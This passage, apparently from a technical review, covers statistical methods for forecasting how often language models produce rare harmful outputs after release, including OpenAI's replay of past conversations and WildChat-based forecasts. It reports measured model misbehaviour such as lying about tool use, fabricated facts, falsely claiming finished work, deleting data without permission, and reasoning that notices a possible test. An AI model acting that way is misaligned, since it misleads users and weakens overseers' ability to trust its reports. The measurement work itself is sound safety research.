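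In most of these experiments, "elicitation probability" meant the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, or one keyword after the words leading up to it. This chance can be calculated exactly from the model's word probabilities, but it excludes every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the responses that contained the keyword. The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest tested value would remain the highest. When a deployment set contained a prompt with an elicitation probability above 50 percent but the test set did not, the forecast exceeded 50 percent three quarters of the time.

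Sampling creates a new problem when the probabilities are small. If 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and each gets 100 responses, about 95 will produce at least one harmful response and about five will produce two or more. The ten highest estimates would be 1 or 2 percent, and a line fitted to them would reflect only chance. Sampling new responses to those ten prompts would reveal the error.

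### Prompts from one distribution

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Both assumptions held in their experiments because the test and deployment sets came from one collection of generated prompts. The results are therefore good evidence about the straight line for prompts of this kind, but they do not show that a developer's test prompts resemble what the public will send. Jones and colleagues leave such differences to later research and hope that past queries will often represent future ones.

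It also suggests that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores cover one tenfold range of rarity. A forecast for 90,000 prompts extends the line across about two more tenfold ranges, and a forecast for a billion extends it across six.

Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a test can miss an entire kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore treat the presence of the riskiest kinds of prompt in the test as a separate assumption from the straight tail.

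If the two distributions differ, even only slightly by standard measures, the forecast can be wrong by any amount at a large enough deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum give a partial remedy. If the developer is confident that prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test pool, they can forecast as though the deployment had ten times as many prompts. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 10 to 32 percent. The factor of ten has to come from knowledge about users, since the test scores contain no information about it.

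### Better estimates for each prompt

Later researchers have mostly improved the inputs to the forecast. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replace the probability of one fixed sentence with the probability that a judge model rates the response as harmful. They estimate it by *importance sampling*. First they alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, and then they sample k responses x₁, …, x_k from this unsafe version. The estimate is

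$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives harmful responses one time in 10,000 and the unsafe one does so one time in ten, then 500 samples should include about 50 harmful responses, each counting for about a thousandth. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of including none. Across the benchmarks, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator usually cannot use it on a commercial model.

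Angell and colleagues also show that a single response can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request mattered as much. One innocuous-looking paraphrase raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in ten million to 28 percent.

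These differences between wordings complicate the forecast. Angell and colleagues wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, then randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. From the test set, they accurately predicted how likely the deployment set was to contain a prompt above a given level of risk. But with 25 paraphrases per request, practically every request had some in both sets. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of old requests much more than forecasts about new requests.

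The researchers also made this forecast without a tail model. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the estimated chance that n new prompts include at least one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. This estimate is zero for any τ above the highest tested value, even though exchangeability implies a 70 percent chance that the riskiest prompt across both sets was in the deployment set. The formula works when the deployment set is about twice the size of the test set, as it was here, but it cannot replace the straight-line tail model when deployment is 100 times as large.

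Other researchers have estimated the probabilities of still rarer responses to a fixed prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) does so by repeatedly modifying sampled responses towards more unusual ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found that this approach never reached their test events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then reweights the results, and they tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events, 128 samples from a trained copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that precise estimates for individual prompts could be used in the forecast of Jones and colleagues.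 This would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but the forecast would still assume the shape of the tail beyond them.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead assumes that the hidden success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This assumption specifies the form of de Finetti's μ. It gives a simple formula for the chance that repeated attempts succeed, but a beta curve that fits the common rates well can still be wrong about the rare high rates.

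A developer can avoid extrapolating to untested prompts by specifying the prompt distribution exactly and sampling its dangerous parts more heavily. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmarks that models have almost mastered, and estimates error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts using a second model's vocabulary, then search in stages for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. The method needs only the target model's responses, and as few as 200 of them. But the estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, and users' prompts do not come from the distribution the method samples. Eshra and colleagues describe the estimates as "controlled reference measures",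 not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### The straight line on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the original forecast on 85,601 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot and the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 tested prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall was a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend from smaller to larger models.

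A test of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used. The direction of the forecast error also varied. For a similar measure on a larger set of flagged conversations, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 tested prompts and too high with 5,000, though deployment was ten times the size of the test in both cases. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that forecasts run too high when scores have a ceiling, because the line continues past it. A developer whose forecast is cautious at one test size therefore can't assume it will be cautious at another.

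Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. The first attempts on the toxic prompts also improved the forecast, but the resulting models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Because a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

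## Replaying recent conversations before a release: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts

Any forecast of harmful outputs depends on test prompts that resemble what users will send later. If a developer has an earlier model in use, its logs are a good source of such prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used recent conversations to forecast how often its next model would misbehave, and compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

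In this method, called *deployment simulation*, OpenAI draws user messages uniformly at random from conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*). The unreleased model writes a new reply to each prefix, and a grader, another language model, flags replies that show a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

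### What the replay assumes

Let X be the new model and Y the current one. The forecast for a category of misbehaviour c is an average of elicitation probabilities over old prefixes, and the rate after release is an average over new ones:

$$r_c(X\to Y)=E_{h\sim D_Y}[q_c(h)],\qquad r_c(X)=E_{h\sim D_X}[q^*_c(h)].$$

D_Y and D_X are the distributions of prefixes in the two periods. Prefix h has elicitation probability q_c(h) in the replay and q*_c(h) in the live product. The two averages are equal if the old and new prefixes are exchangeable and the new model behaves the same in the replay as in the product.

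Uniform sampling makes the sampled conversations exchangeable within the old traffic, but extending exchangeability to later traffic is a judgement. That judgement implies that a January conversation and a March conversation could swap dates without changing any probability. The forecast requires only that the average elicitation probability stay the same, even if the topics change.

The prefixes would change even if the users and their interests did not, because every prefix after a user's first message contains replies from the old model, while in real use it will contain replies from the new one. If the new model refuses a dangerous request early on, the user may give up and never reach the later turns where the old model went wrong. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

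The sampling error is simpler here than in a full grid of users and prompts. ChatGPT has so many users that a uniform sample of a few hundred thousand conversations will rarely include the same person twice, so the conversations are nearly independent given the shared factor α.

### The data and the preregistered tests

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments:

| Model | Dates of conversations | Approximate number |
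|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

OpenAI made the GPT-5.4 forecasts by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. The newest of these were nearly six weeks old when the March window opened, and many dated from the Christmas holidays. The forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hate, and most of the other nine concerned deception, such as inventing search results.

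On 6 March, before the release, OpenAI preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts by filing them and the planned tests with a public registry. After the release, the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the validation results until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcomes, though not made entirely before deployment. The results for earlier models are retrospective.

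The team compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. For each category, the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their failure rates in use, both on a logarithmic scale, and used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. The team could use this second method for only nine categories.

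To score a forecast p against an observed share k, the tests used

$$-\,k\log p-(1-k)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest on average when p is the true rate. For each category, the team subtracted the simpler method's score from the simulation's and then averaged these differences over the categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that favour the simulation at least as much as the real one.

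### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For the nine categories that allow a comparison, three launches give 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall:

| Correct predictions | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Challenging prompts | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |

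Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 launch. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the prompts could not indicate a direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted 84 percent of the large changes correctly.

Predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and launch had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This sounds better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was also the same, a factor of about 1.5. Some of the forecasts were as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

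| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The preregistered test found no evidence that the simulation predicted better than the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours: the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a much worse one if lying about tools were excluded.

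Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this division favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less than that in the second. Before a release, the developer doesn't know which group a category belongs to and can only see which forecasts differ from the previous rate. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from it by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of these were right about the direction of the change and three were wrong (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking).

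The comparison with challenging prompts went through three versions:

| Version of the forecasts | Against previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, blind to outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

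The last row shows the result after the team corrected two mistakes it found during the analysis, one in each of the simpler methods. Both corrections made the simulation look less impressive. Because the team made them after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. The nine categories are also weaker evidence than nine separate experiments, since they share one launch, one replay system and one grader.

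Much of the simulation's advantage here came from weaknesses in the alternative. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, so the forecast from the fitted line was only 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4. The prompts are also biased, because OpenAI chose them for having made earlier models fail. A new model that fails just as often, but on different messages, will look safer on these prompts than it is.

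### Why the largest errors occurred

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast, about three flagged replies in 200,000, was too low by a factor of 21. The small count cannot explain an error this large, because three cases are compatible with a true rate of at most about 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the causes of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This divides the error into two factors:

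$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares two replays of the same model in the same test environment, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares a replay with the live product on the same traffic, so it measures how closely the test environment reproduces the live product. The two errors can partly cancel: if old conversations raise a forecast by 50 percent and the test environment then halves it, the result is only 25 percent too low.

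The largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the test used different software from the live product to generate replies. OpenAI has since fixed this.

In the Aldous–Hoover formula, the environment error is a change in α between the test and the deployment. All 200,000 replays shared this error, so the forecasts' error bars, which reflect only the number of conversations, were far too narrow.

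A developer can estimate this error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times as high. Applying the same ratio to GPT-5.4 raises its forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. This correction assumes that the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which is doubtful when a behaviour depends on a tool that only one of them often uses.

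The factor of 2.5 is some evidence that old and new conversations are exchangeable, but it comes from a single pair of similar models. The paper warns against treating the results as evidence about larger changes in what a model can do. If a new model could manage people's bank accounts, people would start making requests that rarely appear in old conversations.

### Rates that drift within one deployment

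The team also looked at how misbehaviour rates changed from week to week while the same model remained in use. In the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between models. In the categories with the largest variation, it varied more between models.

This counts against exchangeability over time. If all the conversations with one model were exchangeable, shuffling their dates would change nothing, and weekly rates would differ only by chance. A conversation from two months ago would also be as informative about next week as one from yesterday. But Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts.

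But some of the weekly variation must be chance. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations come to about 27,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 12 per 100,000 would appear about three times in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve with no real change. For a behaviour with a rate of 250 per 100,000, chance would usually keep the weekly figures within about 25 percent of the average, so larger swings would be real. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during the deployments, so users may not have caused all of the real changes.

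A weaker symmetry might still hold, in which weeks are exchangeable with one another and conversations are exchangeable within each week. This gives a row-exchangeable grid with weeks as the rows. The forecast's precision then depends mostly on the number of weeks observed. If weekly rates had a standard deviation of 30 percent around a stable average, seven weeks of data would forecast the average of the next two with a standard error of about 24 percent, even with unlimited conversations in every week. If rates followed a trend, such as rising steadily as people learned new tricks, the weeks would not be exchangeable either.

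### The detection floor

OpenAI also used an automated audit to search the conversations for kinds of misbehaviour it had not thought to look for. The third preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more.

The team obtained this figure by assuming that the audit notices any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten such behaviours to find. To keep the total chance of missing any of them at or below 5 percent, each one may have at most a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For rare events, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ, so the requirement is

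$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\le0.005.$$

The smallest λ that satisfies this is 20, so the sample must contain 20 cases on average to reliably include at least ten. With about 700,000 conversations, the floor is 20/700,000, or 0.00286 percent (one case in 35,000).

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, as the hypothesis predicted. But this floor applies to conversations after release. Under the same assumptions, a replay of 200,000 conversations has a floor of 0.01 percent, so a new behaviour would have to be more than three times as common for the developer to count on finding it before release.

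The assumption that an audit will notice ten examples among 700,000 conversations is also a strong one. If the audit needed 50, the floor after release would rise to 0.01 percent. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a retrospective test in which it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues accept that the test provides only limited evidence.

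Estimating the rate of a known behaviour requires fewer cases, since the grader can be told what to look for. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, according to its research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Finding such failures requires deliberate attacks on the model or the tail methods described earlier.

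### Whose conversations the forecasts describe

The main study covered only GPT-5-series "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. It left out several kinds of traffic:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for individual conversations;
- OpenAI's employees;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations;
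- other companies' products that reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- conversations with file attachments.

The estimates therefore apply to members of the public who use these models in ChatGPT, share their data and attach no files. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data, so the excluded conversations could be harmful more often than the included ones. If the excluded conversations made up 30 percent of the total and had three times the rate of harm, the overall rate would be 1.6 times the forecast.

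Checking the forecasts after release cannot reveal this problem, because OpenAI applied the same exclusions to the new conversations. It also cannot reveal errors in the grader, because they distort both the forecast and the measured rate.

The forecasts also cover the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. OpenAI expects those safeguards to make actual rates of forbidden content lower than forecast, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the next model.

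### Replaying conversations that use tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times during one task to read files, edit them and contact other computers. Many of these tools are *stateful*, meaning that they depend on or change things outside the conversation. A developer usually can't restore every outside system to its condition at the time of the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

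OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator could look at the original conversation and return the same result whenever the new model issued the same command. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

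The team measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asking it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the judge was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones.

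These are good results for a model that behaves much like the original. The recorded conversation helps less when a new model acts differently, because the simulator then has to make up more of the results of its actions. A new model's unusual actions are what the developer most needs to forecast. The test was limited to tasks whose code OpenAI had recorded in full, and these may be simpler than the rest.

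### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, predicted that about 56 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy, but called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged significant biases. Nobody has properly checked those predictions against GPT-5.5's actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says a fair comparison was infeasible because the replay system had changed so much.

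The July card's own forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 per 100,000. The card did not list harassment among the significant changes from GPT-5.5, so most of the apparent sixfold improvement since April probably comes from changes in measurement. A forecast can be tested only if α, including the grader and the software, stays fixed until the results are available.

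For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and reported the difference between the replays, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It predicted that GPT-5.6 would produce about 40 percent more forbidden sexual content and about 30 percent fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI did not adjust the card's results for the number of categories tested. At the significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone could produce up to about two apparent changes in every 20 categories.

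The new replay system was more faithful than the one behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for forbidden content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

For coding tasks inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. This is a useful check, although the card gives no precise comparison.

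OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour of this kind in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the simulated versions fooled the judge only 42.6 percent of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test more often than the reasoning in the original traffic. OpenAI also cautions that the result does not directly measure how the model will behave outside the company, since employees and the public give it different tasks.

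The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to actual traffic because he thinks typical behaviour matters more than adversarial prompts for most kinds of forbidden content. Outside researchers can't check the forecasts against ChatGPT's real conversations, which only OpenAI has. They can replay public collections such as WildChat instead, but these conversations are older and come from different users.

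## Old public conversations as a substitute for current traffic: WildChat

Old public conversations are not exchangeable with current traffic, so a forecast based on them needs a justification other than exchangeability. OpenAI has compared such forecasts with its own private data, and mathematical theory exists for populations that differ in a known way.

### Who contributed to WildChat

*WildChat* (2024) describes a collection of one million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, between members of the public and ChatGPT. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for explicit consent to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. They used the models between April 2023 and May 2024 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Offering access there probably attracted people who already knew the site, and the consent requirement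 may have put off anyone with something private to discuss.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among users active on ten days or fewer, the subjects differed a great deal:

| Subject | Share in WildChat | Share in Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
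| Entertainment | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

They conclude that WildChat over-represents proficient, heavy users and does not represent typical conversations with AI. It also contains many prompts that repeat one template, as if a computer program had sent them.

The mix also changed over time. Requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 percent of WildChat tasks over the study period, so even WildChat's early and late conversations are not exchangeable. In the Copilot data, individual users changed their habits very little. Most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, so a researcher who followed the same people for a year would have missed most of it.

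### How well the old conversations predicted current rates

OpenAI replayed about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with newer models writing the final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. Williams and colleagues report results for three models, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add two older ones.

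| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall error | Mean factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private conversations | 95% of forecasts within 1.04 orders of magnitude |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
| The same, if the grader cannot see the model's reasoning | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.0 |

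An error of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 11. If a researcher forecasts 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the error is no larger than that, the actual rate could be from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. That range is far too wide to show whether a model meets a strict limit. The forecast can still separate common failures from rare ones, since the rates in the study spanned four orders of magnitude.

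Because some failures are common in every model, both publications also compared models within each category. Williams and colleagues used the WildChat replay to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models in each category by their WildChat rates and by their actual rates, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its actual rate, although the models that wrote the earlier replies in WildChat predate that behaviour.

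The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. These include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. The post puts their errors at about 37 times those of the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the mean error factor of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. No error factor can be below 1, so if 3.6 is an ordinary average, the six could average at most about 4.5. The two figures must come from different calculations, which the post does not explain. Larger errors for the agentic categories are still plausible, because WildChat contains little agentic use. About 67 percent of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

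### Reweighting the old conversations

If a researcher knows how the old and new populations differ, they can correct for it by giving some conversations more weight. Let P_test(x) be the probability of a conversation prefix x in the test data and P_dep(x) its probability in the *deployment distribution*, the mix of users, prompts and conditions that the model meets after release. Let q(x) be the elicitation probability of x. The harmful-output rate in deployment is then

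$$\sum_x P_{\text{dep}}(x)\,q(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,w(x)\,q(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test data, with each prefix weighted by w(x). To estimate it, the researcher adds up the weights of the harmful conversations and divides by the total weight.

This works only if q(x) is the same in both settings. *Covariate shift* is the standard term for a change in the inputs that leaves the outcome for any given input unchanged. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same weights to correct for it. The weights cannot correct for a difference in the shared factor α, such as one caused by a test environment handling tools differently from the live product.

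Suppose 2 percent of the old conversations are technical, compared with 30 percent of current ones:

| Kind of conversation | Share of test data | Share of deployment | Weight | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2% | 30% | 15 | 0.2% |
| Other | 98% | 70% | 0.71 | 0.01% |

The unweighted rate is about 0.014 percent, while the weighted rate is 0.067 percent, nearly five times as high.

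The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few conversations now carry much of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is simply n. In the example, 100,000 conversations have an effective sample size of 20,000.

Even that is too optimistic here. The sample contains only 2,000 technical conversations, of which about four will be harmful, and those four determine most of the estimate. The estimate's standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, the same as we would get from about 7,400 conversations sampled directly from deployment. The formula is accurate when harm is equally common in every kind of conversation, but it overstates precision when harm is concentrated in the heavily weighted kinds.

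The gap is larger in an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), where the weight is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everything else. The formula would reduce the effective sample size by only about a sixth, but error bounds based on the largest weight would divide it by 21. Dividing by 21 would be right for a rare harm that occurred only in the small group.

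Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They built prediction intervals meant to contain 90 percent of new measurements, then changed the mix of new measurements. Without weights, the intervals contained only 82.2 percent. With the correct weights they contained 90.8 percent, and with estimated weights 91.0 percent.

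To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it gives a case a probability c of being new, the case's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). This worked well with five numerical variables, but text is much harder. A classifier could give many current conversations a probability of 1, for example because they mention a recent event, which would make their weights infinite. Even with the wing data, one type of classifier did this in about 2 percent of cases, and the researchers had to cap its probabilities.

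Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around the problem when a simpler variable explains the whole difference between old and current prompts. For example, a researcher could weight WildChat by subject alone, knowing only each subject's share of current traffic. But this assumes that old and new prompts on the same subject have the same distribution. Users with programming questions probably asked for a short piece of code in 2023, while in 2026 they may ask the model to change an entire project.

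Estimating the weights also requires current conversations, which OpenAI has. But OpenAI can replay those conversations directly, so it has little need of WildChat. Outside researchers do need WildChat, but they can't estimate the weights unless OpenAI publishes the shares.

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. If P_test(x) is zero and P_dep(x) is not, the ratio w(x) is undefined, and there are no observed cases to weight. Suppose 10 percent of current conversations ask the model to operate a user's computer, no WildChat conversation does, and the rate for everything else is 0.01 percent. The overall rate could be anything from 0.009 percent to just over 10 percent. Dividing by the total weight hides this problem, because the estimate looks complete but describes only the other 90 percent of conversations.

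### Weighted exchangeability

Reweighting has a symmetry of its own. Tibshirani and colleagues call outcomes Z₁, …, Zₙ *weighted exchangeable* if their joint probability density has the form

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_n)=w_1(z_1)\cdots w_n(z_n)\;g(z_1,\dots,z_n),$$

where reordering its inputs does not change g. In other words, order stops mattering once we divide out a known weight for each position. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

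Suppose someone mixes one deployment conversation in with the test conversations and hides which one it is. Under ordinary exchangeability, each conversation is equally likely to be the one from deployment. Under weighted exchangeability, the probability is proportional to the conversation's weight, so in the example above each technical conversation is 21 times as likely to be the one from deployment as each non-technical conversation.

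Barber, Candès and colleagues (2024), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, asked when de Finetti's theorem carries over. For yes/no outcomes, the weights say how much the odds of harm at position i differ from some common baseline. Call this known factor rᵢ. A de Finetti-type theorem would say that there is a hidden baseline for the odds, and that given this baseline the outcomes are independent, with the odds at position i equal to rᵢ times the baseline. This description fits every infinite weighted exchangeable sequence with these factors exactly when

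$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\min\left(r_i,\frac{1}{r_i}\right)=\infty.$$

If the factors always stay between 1/3 and 3, every term is at least 1/3, so the condition holds. It fails if the odds halve at each step, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to only 1. For that case, Barber and colleagues give a sequence with exactly one harmful outcome, which falls at position i with probability 1/2ⁱ. The sequence is weighted exchangeable, but no mixture of independent outcomes can produce it, because independent outcomes that can each be harmful would sometimes include two harmful ones.

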